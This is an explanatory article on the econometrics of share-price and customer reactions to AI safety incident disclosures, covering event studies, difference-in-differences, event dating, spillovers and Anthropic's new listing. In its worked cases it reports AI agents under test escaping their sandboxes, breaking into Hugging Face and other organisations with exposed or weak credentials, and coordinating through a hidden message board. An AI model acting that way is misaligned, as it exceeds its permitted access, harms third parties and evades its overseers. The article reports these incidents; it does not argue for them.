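# Measuring market reactions to AI safety incident disclosures: event studies, difference-in-differences and their confounds

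## What these studies measure and how

AI developers sometimes disclose that one of their systems has caused harm or come close to it. Investors may then sell the developer's shares, and customers may leave. Economists use two standard designs to measure how such news affects a firm. An event study compares the firm's share return around the news with an estimate of what the return would have been without it. Difference-in-differences compares the change in some outcome at the affected firm, such as its number of customers, with the change over the same period at firms the news is not about. Researchers have long used these designs to study mergers, earnings reports and new regulations. AI developers are harder to study because there are few of them, fewer still have listed shares, and the same news tends to affect them all.

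### Why a share price can show the cost of bad news

A share is a claim on a company's future profits, so its price depends on what investors expect those profits to be. Suppose investors value a developer at $400 billion and then learn of an incident that they expect to cost it $8 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Anyone who has heard the news will want to sell while the price implies a value above $392 billion, so the price falls by about 2%. Cochrane (2013), in *Gene Fama's Nobel Prize*, describes the general mechanism, in which traders compete to act on any signal about future value until the price fully reflects it. Prices appeal to researchers because they can show investors' estimate of the damage within days, whereas the damage itself may take months or years to appear in profits and productivity.

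The share price moves only by the part of the loss that investors had not already priced in. If an incident would cost a company $8 billion and investors had put its chance at one in four, the company's market value would already have been $2 billion lower, and the news would reduce it by only the other $6 billion.

Prices mostly don't reflect private information. Cochrane notes that they usually react strongly when inside information comes out, which they would not do if they already reflected it. So the date that matters is the date of the disclosure, not the incident. If an AI agent breaks out of its test environment in March and nobody outside the laboratory hears of it until July, the reaction comes in July.

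### What counts as a disclosure, and as a reaction

No consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates incidents, which are actual harms, from hazards, which are potential dangers. Its list of harms, as reproduced by beSpacific, includes injury, disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and damaged property. The 2025 paper uses a wider definition that also covers near misses. The wider definition suits market studies better because investors can react to a hazard as readily as to a harm. In 2026, for example, several laboratories disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems, and some of those episodes might count only as hazards under the OECD's terms.

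Most disclosures come from someone other than the developer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched AI incidents from public databases to the securities filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. A report to a regulator may not inform the market either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, gives them 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). But the public cannot obtain those reports through records requests (CalMatters, 2025), and the state's own summary reports begin only in 2027. For these studies, a confidential filing counts as a disclosure only if it leaks.

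"Market reaction" usually means the change in the share price, but it can also mean trading volume or what customers do. These measures can give different results. Volume shows that people were paying attention, but only the price shows whether they thought the firm was worth less. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) studied share reactions to news about the capabilities of AI agents, not their safety. Around one event, on February 24, 2026, abnormal log volume rose to about 0.73 for service vendors and 0.70 for the control firms (roughly double normal trading for both, if the logarithm is natural), but prices fell most sharply in the group whose revenues the technology threatened most directly.

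### The event study

James Dolley published what may be the first event study in 1933. He looked at 95 stock splits and found that the price rose in 57 cases and fell in 26. The modern form dates from the late 1960s, when Ray Ball and Philip Brown studied earnings reports and Eugene Fama, Lawrence Fisher, Michael Jensen and Richard Roll returned to stock splits. Cochrane credits the stock split paper, published in 1969, with launching the literature. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, set out the procedure step by step and noted that the US Supreme Court had implicitly accepted the method in a 1988 case as a way to judge whether information matters to investors. The method is still widely used. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, count 305 articles that refer to it in two leading finance journals between 2010 and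 2025.

The researcher begins by choosing an event window, the days over which to measure the reaction. It normally includes the day of the disclosure and the day after, since companies often publish news once the exchange has closed. Next comes the estimation window, an earlier stretch of perhaps 120 or 250 trading days that shows how the share normally moves. It ends before the event window starts; otherwise the reaction itself would leak into the estimate of normal behaviour. On the estimation window the researcher fits the market model:

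R = a + bM + e

Here R is the share's return on a given day and M is the return on a broad index such as the S&P 500. The constant a is the share's average return on a day when the index does not move, b is its sensitivity to the index, and e is the part of the return that the index does not explain. Ordinary least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of squared e's.

With a and b in hand, the researcher puts in the index return from the event window. The result, a + bM, is the counterfactual return, the estimate of what the share would have done without the disclosure. The abnormal return is what remains:

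abnormal return = R − (a + bM)

If a developer has a = 0 and b = 1.5, and the market falls by 1% on the day of the disclosure, the model predicts a return of −1.5%. If the share actually falls by 5%, the abnormal return is −5% − (−1.5%) = −3.5%. If the market gains 0.4% the next day and the share loses 0.2%, the model predicts +0.6% and the abnormal return is −0.8%. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum over the two-day event window, here −4.3%, or about $17 billion for a company worth $400 billion. Researchers use a significance test to judge whether a fall of that size stands out from the share's ordinary noise.

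MacKinlay tested the method on 600 quarterly earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index. The average abnormal return on the day was +0.965% when earnings beat analysts' forecasts by more than 2.5%, and −0.679% when they fell short by more than 2.5%. When earnings were close to the forecast, it was −0.091%, which is within one standard error of zero. The method therefore detected reactions to surprising earnings and little reaction to expected ones, as it should. However, a one-day window would have missed a good part of the reaction to bad news, because investors had worked out much of that news in advance. The bad-news group's cumulative abnormal return, counted from 20 days before the announcement, had already reached −0.86% by the day before it.

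Without the market model, a researcher would have only the raw fall in the share price, which can mislead badly. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares on November 19, 2026. They fell by more than 10% on the second day, as a sell-off in AI shares spread (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Had the company disclosed an incident that morning, a researcher using the raw return would have attributed the effect of the whole sell-off to the incident. The market model would not have helped much either, because a share with one day of history has no estimation window.

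### Difference-in-differences

In the second design, each firm has two potential outcomes after the disclosure date: Y(1) if the disclosure happens and Y(0) if it does not. The effect on a treated firm, meaning a firm that the disclosure is about, is Y(1) − Y(0). The researcher cannot observe Y(0) for that firm because the disclosure did happen, so they estimate it from the firm's own earlier outcomes and the change at comparison firms.

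The step that makes this legitimate is the parallel trends assumption. Writing E for an average, 1 for the period before and 2 for the period after, Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, state it as

E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | treated] = E[Y₂(0) − Y₁(0) | comparison]

In words: without the disclosure, both groups would have changed by the same amount on average. They need not start at the same level, so a large developer can serve as a comparison for a small one. If the assumption holds, and if nobody reacted before the disclosure, the effect is a difference between two differences:

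effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

An invented example, with paying business customers in thousands:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated firm | 200 | 190 | −10 |
| Comparison firm | 120 | 126 | +6 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −16 |

The treated firm lost 10,000 customers. Judging by the comparison firm's growth, it would have gained 6,000 without the disclosure. Its counterfactual is therefore 206,000 customers, and the estimated effect of the disclosure is a loss of 16,000. With many firms, a regression that gives each firm and each period its own intercept produces the same estimate, along with a standard error.

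The estimate depends on whether growth is measured in customers or in percent. The comparison firm grew by 6,000 customers, or 5%. If the treated firm would also have grown by 5%, rather than by 6,000 customers, its counterfactual is 210,000 customers and the loss is 20,000. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that, in general, parallel trends in a quantity do not imply parallel trends in its logarithm. The choice can change the estimate substantially when AI developers differ greatly in size and are growing fast.

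### The same comparison with a modelled control

Event studies and difference-in-differences look different mainly because finance starts from returns, and a return is already a change in price. Applied to the logarithm of the share price, difference-in-differences gives the treated firm's return minus the comparison firm's return. An event study does the same subtraction but replaces the comparison firm's return with a + bM, the return that a model predicts for the treated share. A researcher can build this model even when no suitable rival exists.

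Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu put both estimators in one framework, which makes their errors easy to compare. If the researcher in the worked case had simply subtracted the market's return, which amounts to setting a = 0 and b = 1, the estimate would have been −5% − (−1%) = −4% instead of −3.5%. The extra half point is the gap in sensitivity, 0.5, times the market's move of −1%. On a day when the market falls by 6%, the same gap produces an error of 3 points, nearly as large as the effect itself. The market model removes this error if it captures everything that normally drives the share, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu think it almost certainly does not. They find that the resulting error is small when windows are short and events fall on unrelated dates. For harder cases they recommend synthetic control, which uses a weighted mix of untreated firms that tracks the treated firm's past returns.

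If AI shares fall together while the rest of the market is flat, a model based on the S&P 500 will include that fall in the estimated effect of the disclosure, whereas a comparison with rival AI firms will subtract it. The drawback of using rivals is that the disclosure may move their shares too.

Either design recovers the cost of a disclosure only under these conditions:

- The researcher knows when the information became public, at least to the day.
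- Nobody acted on the news before the event window opened (researchers call this "no anticipation", though Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, object that the phrase, taken literally, says only that causes come before effects).
- The model or the comparison firms give a valid counterfactual, so that they show what would have happened to the treated firm without the disclosure.
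- The disclosure has no spillovers onto the firms or the index that serve as the control.
- No other news that bears on the treated firm's value arrives in the same window.
- The disclosures that a study averages together are similar enough for the average to mean something.

### Whose loss, and compared with what

The assumption of no spillovers is hard to believe for AI developers. A handful of companies sell similar products built in similar ways, so bad news about one is also news about the others. It may drive customers away from all of them or toward a rival. Researchers therefore have to specify which of three quantities they are measuring: the firm's own loss, the loss to the whole industry, or the firm's loss relative to its rivals.

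Go back to the $400 billion developer with an abnormal return of −3.5% on the day of the disclosure, and give it rivals worth $1,200 billion in total. The disclosure could move the rivals either way:

| | Rivals fall by 2% | Rivals rise by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own loss | $14 billion | $14 billion |
| The industry's loss | $38 billion | $2 billion |
| The firm's loss relative to rivals | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |

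An event study against a broad index estimates the first row. Difference-in-differences with rivals as the comparison firms estimates the last row, even if the paper labels the result differently. In the left-hand column, that design would report a mild penalty of 1.5 points on a day when the industry lost $38 billion. The relative loss is still useful because it comes closest to measuring how much more a developer loses when it has the incident itself than when a competitor does.

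None of the three studies measures harm to the public. A harm affects the share price only to the extent that investors expect it to cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost sales. Allmendinger and colleagues give indirect evidence of how much harm share prices can miss. Companies registered with the US securities regulator must disclose the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information ecosystem. For example, changes to Google's search algorithms in November 2024 cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80%, but the filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, included no risk of that type before or after. Filings are not prices, though, and a company may leave out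 a risk that investors already know about. Share prices can also fall when the public is unharmed. News that a test agent got into an outside system and damaged nothing could cost shareholders billions.

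## Dating the disclosure and saying what it revealed

To measure a loss of this kind, a researcher has to know when investors learned of the incident and what they learned. With an earnings report, both are easy to determine because the company announces the date in advance and publishes everything at once. News of the 2026 AI incidents came out in pieces over nearly five months, from a victim, several developers, outside reviewers and unnamed sources in Brussels.

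### Setting the event date

The event date is the first trading session in which investors could act on the news. Regular trading in US shares runs from 9:30 am to 4 pm New York time, so the event date for news published at 5 pm on a Tuesday is Wednesday.

On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) is time-stamped 3:45 pm in New York, so investors had at least the last fifteen minutes of that day's session to react. That makes July 21 the event date, even though it was already evening in Europe and most of the reaction would fall on July 22. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is dated July 30 but gives no time of day. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its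 cage* (Chan, 2026) covered it at 8:31 the next morning, an hour before the market opened. A window of July 30 and 31 therefore includes the first trading after the disclosure, whether Anthropic published before or after the market closed on July 30.

Incident databases are a convenient but risky source of dates. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in its public incident monitor, is dated September 1. The incidents happened between April and July, and Anthropic had disclosed them on July 30. The later date probably reflects coverage of Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a follow-up published on August 31. A study that used the monitor's date would place the event 23 trading days late and leave the real reaction inside the estimation window.

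A longer event window allows for some uncertainty about the disclosure date but adds noise. If abnormal returns are independent from one day to the next, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the number of days. A daily standard deviation of 1% becomes about 1.4% over two days and 3.2% over ten, so a reaction must be more than twice as large to be detected in a ten-day window as in a two-day one.

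### One incident with several dates

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face case puts the break-in between July 11 and 13. Public disclosure came on Thursday, July 16, in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the intrusion, but it did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI's security staff noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it with Hugging Face on July 20. Public attribution came on July 21, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

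Even July 21 is not a clean event date for OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI had described a separate incident the day before, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment. Kahn and Forlini identify that model as one of those that attacked Hugging Face. They add that Anthropic had previously reported an escape by its own Mythos model. An attentive investor would therefore have thought such incidents possible, and perhaps likely, before July 21.

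The July 21 statement was also incomplete, and OpenAI called its findings preliminary. By July 24 other executives were pressing the company for more details (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). On July 28 OpenAI added that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and a few more accounts during other tests. It also named the outside software involved, Artifactory, which is made by JFrog, a listed company. Hugging Face had by then published a much longer report, and *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) listed what was still unknown.

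On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had gained access to the systems of three organisations. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests. The next day, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI first revealed that its agents had coordinated through a hidden message board, according to Fortune (2026). On August 26 OpenAI released its technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, released an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their findings made the incident look much larger than before, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Google disclosed a similar case in September.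 In October the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information, and on December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations.

Suppose a listed developer had been in OpenAI's position in July, and its shares had abnormal returns of −0.3% on July 16, −0.2% on July 17, −0.6% on July 20, −0.5% on July 21 and −2.4% on July 22, then a total of −0.9% over the next five sessions. Daily noise is 1%, as above. All these figures are invented.

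| Window | What the study takes as the event | Cumulative abnormal return | Standard deviation of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face reports an intrusion | −0.5% | 1.4% |
| July 21 | OpenAI's statement, by calendar date | −0.5% | 1.0% |
| July 21–22 | OpenAI's statement and the next session | −2.9% | 1.4% |
| July 20–22 | The same, plus the earlier escape | −3.5% | 1.7% |
| July 16–29 | Everything up to the wider scope | −4.9% | 3.2% |

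The estimate varies by a factor of almost ten. The ten-day window shows the largest loss, but it is only about one and a half times the noise and would fail the usual test of significance, while the two-day loss of 2.9% would just pass. Both windows are valid, but the two-day window measures the reaction to the news that OpenAI was responsible, while the ten-day window measures the reaction to the whole affair, along with whatever else moved the share. On July 17, for instance, technology shares fell around the world for other reasons (Edwards, 2026, *Tech stocks lead steep global sell-off as investors lose faith*).

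Leaks can move the market reaction even earlier. Hugging Face had told law enforcement and outside forensic specialists about the intrusion by the time it published. Anthropic informed its testing partner and began contacting the three affected organisations on July 27, three days before the public heard. Anyone who knew early could have traded on the news or passed it on. Researchers usually check for leaks by adding up abnormal returns over the days before the event date. A steady fall suggests a leak, and they can then start the event window earlier, though this adds noise. The check is weak because returns can also fall for a few days by chance.

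### Guessing who was responsible

Between July 16 and July 21, investors knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose model it ran on. Suppose they had suspected four developers equally and expected the one responsible to lose $8 billion. Each developer would lose $2 billion on July 16, and the three that weren't responsible would regain that amount on July 21.

An event study dated July 21 would measure only the remaining $6 billion loss for the developer responsible. Comparing that developer with the other three would give the correct $8 billion, because their recovery adds back the missing $2 billion, but a reader could easily mistake that recovery for business won from the developer responsible. The industry as a whole would lose $8 billion on July 16 and nothing on July 21.

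The Challenger disaster is a real case of this kind. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, at 11:39 am New York time, while the stock market was open. Michael Maloney and Harold Mulherin (2003), in *The Complexity of Price Discovery in an Efficient Market*, followed the shares of its four main contractors, Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Morton Thiokol and Rockwell International, through the day. All four fell at first. Sell orders for Morton Thiokol so outnumbered buy orders that the exchange briefly halted trading in it. By the close, with the cause of the disaster not yet established, Morton Thiokol was down nearly 12%, while the other three had lost between 2% and a little over 3%. Months later, a presidential commission traced the disaster to a seal in the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol had made.

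Morton Thiokol lost about 9 percentage points in an afternoon relative to the average of the other three companies. This is good evidence that prices can reflect the answer to a technical question before any official gives it. It is less clear how the answer got into the price, because Maloney and Mulherin could not identify the informed traders who put it there. Part of the gap may also have had little to do with blame, since the shares of a company that depended more on the shuttle programme would fall further even if investors held all four equally responsible. This is also a single case, and it is famous because investors turned out to be right.

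Among the AI incidents, the closest parallel is JFrog. OpenAI said on July 21 that a flaw in an outside vendor's software had played a part, but did not name the vendor. JFrog's shares fell 7.95% the next day, after an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James suggested that the software might be JFrog's (Asuncion, 2026, *JFrog Stock Fell 8% in a Day*). OpenAI confirmed this six days later. A study that used the confirmation as the event date would miss the fall.

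But the evidence is weaker than in the Challenger case. The fall of 7.95% is a raw return, and another bank, Morgan Stanley, had downgraded the share the day before. The analyst who named JFrog also wrote that the incident would not be especially damaging even if his guess was right. JFrog's shares are also volatile. Globes' *JFrog tumbles 25% after launch of Claude Code Security* (2026) reported that they dropped by about 25% in February when Anthropic launched a security tool. Some who sold in July may have been reacting to what AI models can now do to software like JFrog's, regardless of who had made the flawed product.

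Investors also could not trade the main suspects in July directly, as they could the shuttle contractors, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares.

### Was the December report news?

Anthropic had a share price by December 4, and the report of planned EU investigations at first looks like a usable event. *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻, reports that the share price reached a record $124.17 that morning, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 am in New York, 5.45% below the previous close. A researcher who knew only the date might attribute the drop to the investigations.

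The timing makes that unlikely. 东方财富网's *Anthropic与OpenAI因AI智能体逃逸问题面临欧盟正式调查* (2026), a one-line item on a Chinese financial site, relayed news of the investigations at 2:02 am Beijing time on December 5, or 1:02 pm on December 4 in New York. Such sites usually repeat headlines within minutes. If this one did, the morning's fall came about three hours before Bloomberg's report. The right comparison would be between the price just before Bloomberg published and the price about an hour later.

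Opening the window on December 3 instead of December 4 turns the measured fall into a rise. Anthropic gained 8.3% on December 3, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), so at 9:47 on December 4 the share was still 2.4% above its December 2 close (1.083 × 0.9455 = 1.024). Neither the fall nor the rise has much to do with Brussels. The same share had risen 15.86% on November 30, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reported.

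Even with the hour right, the report may have told investors little that was new. The incidents had been public since July. The Commission's inquiry had been public since mid-October, when Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report of it, along with lawyers' doubts about whether the EU's AI Act covered the case. Anthropic listed its shares a month later, so everyone who bought them could have known about both the incidents and the inquiry. Bloomberg added that formal proceedings might open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). The Commission said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. If investors already put the chance of a formal investigation at 70% and the report raised it to 90%, they had reason to price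 in only another fifth of what they expected an investigation to cost.

That cost may be small. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales, which is 0.15% of market value for a company worth 20 times its yearly sales. An investigation could cost the company more in other ways, such as restrictions on selling in Europe, but the fine alone would be hard to reconcile with a 5% fall in market value.

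Old news sometimes moves prices. Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev's *Contagious Speculation and a Cure for Cancer* (2001) describes how shares in the biotechnology company EntreMed rose from about $12 to about $52 in one trading day in May 1998, after a front-page *New York Times* article on its cancer research. *Nature* and the *Times* had both reported the same findings more than five months earlier. So if Anthropic's shares had fallen at one o'clock on December 4, that would have shown that investors were paying attention, but not necessarily that they had learned anything new.

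### When developers choose the date

Event studies work best when the timing of the news is unrelated to the firm's other circumstances. The Challenger disaster met that condition, but a voluntary disclosure may not, because the developer decides whether and when to publish.

A developer's freedom to choose whether to disclose an incident depends on who else knows about it. OpenAI had little, because Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack and might have traced it to OpenAI without help. Anthropic had more, because the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything, and the public might never have found out if Anthropic had said nothing. A sample of disclosed incidents therefore leaves out those that developers kept quiet, which may be the ones where they expected the worst market reaction. If so, an average over the disclosed incidents would understate what disclosure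 typically costs.

OpenAI's disclosure also prompted Anthropic's. Anthropic says it began its review on July 23 in response to the Hugging Face case and by the next day had found all three incidents in the records of 141,006 test runs. It published six days later and urged other laboratories to search their own records. Disclosures can therefore cluster because laboratories are searching their records, even if incidents happen no more often than before.

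The first disclosure reduces the market reaction to the second, which is a problem for event studies. Suppose investors think there is a 10% chance that developer B has had an incident that would cost it $8 billion, so B's value is already $0.8 billion lower. Developer A then discloses an incident of its own, investors raise their estimate for B to 60%, and B loses another $4 billion that day. When B discloses its incident, it loses the remaining $3.2 billion. A study of B's disclosure would report less than half of the cost, and a study of A's disclosure that used B as a comparison firm would also be wrong.

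B has a reason to wait for such a moment, because its own announcement then produces a smaller fall and it can describe its incident as the milder one. Anthropic drew this contrast in its statement, saying that OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out, whereas Claude had gone through an open connection that should not have been there. It called its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The contrast may be accurate, but it affects what the return on July 30 or 31 could measure, since investors learned from the same document about three new incidents and about reasons to think them less serious than OpenAI's.

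Once two laboratories have searched their records and published what they found, investors may also become suspicious of those that have published nothing. A developer can lose value on that suspicion alone, and a list of disclosure dates would not include that developer.

### Good news inside bad news

When an agent breaks into a well-defended company, investors learn two things. The developer failed to contain the agent, which points to lawsuits, stricter rules and wary customers. The agent is also very capable, and capability is what the developer sells. If the safety news lowers the expected profits of the $400 billion developer discussed earlier by $8 billion and the capability news raises them by $7 billion, the developer's value falls by $1 billion, or 0.25%. With daily noise of 1%, a researcher could not distinguish that fall from zero and would conclude that investors did not care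 about safety, even though the safety news alone had lowered the developer's value by $8 billion.

An investor could have read OpenAI's statement of July 21 as an admission or as an advertisement. OpenAI called the case an unprecedented cyber incident involving "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and said that one of the models was more capable than anything it had released. It also argued that such models could help defenders find weaknesses first, and invited security teams to apply for access.

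Later disclosures gave investors less reason to expect a powerful new product. On July 28 OpenAI said that the stronger model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. In August JFrog (2026) wrote that the chain of events had taken 3 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that run AI models, which makes it seem less likely that a customer could do the same thing cheaply. Such news can lower the share price without making the developer look any less safe, and a long event window would wrongly count that drop as part of the loss caused by the incident.

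Anthropic's case offers a rough way to separate the safety signal from the capability signal. Anthropic says Claude used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities, so the disclosure was safety news with little capability news. The difference between the two companies' share price reactions would have roughly measured how investors valued the capability news, but only under two large assumptions, that both companies had listed shares in July and that investors judged the safety failures about equally serious.

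Other companies' shares can also help, because a more capable model is good for its developer and bad for firms whose products it might replace. If a disclosure leaves the developer's share price unchanged but lowers the share prices of companies that make competing security tools, it is more plausible that opposing effects cancelled out than that investors were indifferent. JFrog would be a poor choice for this test because investors had a separate reason to sell it in July. Customer numbers have the same problem, because a hospital may leave over the same news that brings in a security firm. But a researcher who can count the two groups separately would see both changes, which a single share price cannot show.

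### Whether reporting rules give better dates

For a market study, who can read a mandatory report matters more than its legal deadline. The deadline does make mandatory reports look like a better source of dates, because it leaves developers less choice about when to report.

| Rule | Deadline | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | State officials; the public gets only summaries, from 2027 |
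| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 2027 | 72 hours | State officials |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| US securities rules on cyber incidents | Four business days after the company judges the incident material | Everyone, at once |

Reports under the California, New York and EU rules are confidential, so they affect share prices only if they leak. They can also make disclosures harder to date, because they increase the number of people who might talk. In the October inquiry, for example, the Commission sent its questions privately, and investors learned of them when journalists did. Bloomberg's December report also relied on people familiar with the matter. The publication dates of both stories depended on when someone with inside knowledge chose to talk.

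The California law may not have covered the July incidents in any case. Its definition of a critical safety incident requires death or bodily injury for most kinds of event, including loss of control over a model, but the agents in July took credentials and data. In the EU, it is unclear whether the Act's research exemption applies to the incidents. Stanciuc reports that they might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, while legal experts doubt that the Act covers such failures.

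Only the US securities rule produces a public document with an exact time. Since 2023, listed companies have had to report material cyber incidents on Form 8-K, and the regulator's website records to the second when it accepted each filing. A company still has some control over the date, because the four days it has to file begin when it decides that the incident is material, not when it discovers it. The rule covers incidents on the company's own systems, so when a developer's agent breaks into someone else's, the clearer duty to report falls on the victim, if the victim is listed. The filing often comes after a blog post or news story, and the event date is then that of the earlier publication.

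A deadline of this length would have changed little in July. OpenAI published one day after it made the connection with Hugging Face. Anthropic, then unlisted and outside the rule, published on the fourth business day after it identified its three incidents. Its longer delay came before any such deadline could have started to run, because the earliest incident dated from April and nobody at the company had noticed.

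## Finding a price or a customer measure for each developer

When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in July 2026, neither company's shares traded on an exchange. Anthropic has since listed. For most other developers, researchers still have to use the share price of a parent company or large shareholder, prices from private deals, or data on customers.

### Which developers have a share price

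| Developer | Status in early December 2026 | Price available |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed on Nasdaq since November 19 | Its own share, with 11 closing prices by December 4 |
| Zhipu and MiniMax | Listed in Hong Kong since January | Their own shares, with over 200 closing prices each |
| Google | Owned by Alphabet | Alphabet's share |
| Meta | Listed, with AI as one part of the business | Meta's share |
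| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, which listed in June | SpaceX's share |
| OpenAI | Private, with a listing in preparation | Shares of its investors, and private deals |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Mistral | Private at the start of 2026 | Occasional funding rounds |

The Chinese companies Zhipu and MiniMax have the longest price histories of any listed companies whose main business is building large AI models. They would be the easiest to study, but neither was involved in the July incidents.

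Google and Meta have decades of share prices, but news about their AI has a smaller effect on the price of a whole group. An $8 billion loss is 2% of a developer worth $400 billion but only 0.2% of a group worth $4 trillion, roughly Alphabet's size. The same problem affects xAI. SpaceX bought it in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX itself at $1 trillion, so xAI made up a fifth of the combined company. SpaceX then raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Its share price may also react to Anthropic's incidents, because Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. That figure comes from AiSeek's automated news summary *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

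In June, OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially for an IPO (CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). A confidential filing starts the regulator's review but does not create a market price.

### Anthropic's first eleven sessions

Anthropic sold its shares to the first investors at $83. Trading opened on November 19 at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reported. News reports give or imply these later closing prices:

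| Close on | Price | Change since the row above | Sessions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 19 | $97.17 | | |
| November 20 | $88.30 | −9.1% | 1 |
| November 25 | about $82.80 | −6.2% | 3 |
| November 27 | about $91.90 | +11.0% | 1 |
| November 30 | $106.45 | +15.9% | 1 |
| December 2 | about $111.80 | +5.0% | 2 |
| December 3 | about $121.00 | +8.3% | 1 |

The approximate prices are calculated from reported percentage changes, including the 10.98% rise in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). The $106.45 close is CNBC's figure, as reported by AiSeek. A real study would use exchange data, since news reports contain errors. For example, MarketWatch's column *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) puts the first day of trading on a Wednesday, but it was a Thursday.

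By the close on December 4, the share had 11 closing prices and therefore ten daily returns. The 17% gain from $83 to $97.17 isn't a daily return, because Anthropic and its banks set the $83 price before trading began and only investors they allotted shares to could buy at it. Someone who bought when trading opened lost 13% by the close that day.

These returns are also very large, with a typical daily move of about 7.5% even if the share moved as evenly as possible within the two rows that cover several sessions. The true figure must be higher, because CNA's *Nvidia, Anthropic end sharply lower as AI selloff resumes* (2026) reported a sharp fall on November 24, inside one of those rows. A one-day reaction would have to reach about 15%, or roughly $240 billion at the December 3 price, to stand out from this noise. Adjusting for the market would remove some of the noise, but ten returns are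 very few for estimating the adjustment.

The dollar value of an abnormal return depends on which shares are counted. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a valuation of $1.5 trillion at the $83 price, but the 13.4 billion shares outstanding are worth only $1.1 trillion at that price. The larger figure probably includes shares that Anthropic may still issue to staff with stock options and to holders of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. An abnormal return of −5% is therefore a loss of $55 billion if only outstanding shares are counted, or $75 billion using the larger valuation.

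### Why a new listing trades unusually

Anthropic's offering covered 1.127 billion shares, about 8.4% of the company, according to MarketWatch. On the first day, 857 million shares changed hands, about three quarters of the offering. With so few shares for sale, a few large holders can move the price a long way by buying or selling.

A small float also makes it harder to bet against a share. An investor who expects the price to fall borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less, but there may be few to borrow in the first weeks of trading. Pessimists then influence the price less than optimists do, and bad news about safety may take longer to affect it.

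The banks that sell a new share often support its price. They sell about 15% more shares than the planned offering, so they owe shares to their customers. If the price drops below the offer price, they buy the shares they owe in the market, which slows the fall. If the price rises, they use an option to buy them from the company at the offer price. A safety disclosure during the support period might therefore produce an artificially small fall. Anthropic's banks had an option on 147 million shares and had used it by November 20, as Dina reported. They no longer needed to buy in the market, which may be one reason the share fell as low as $73.85 the following week.

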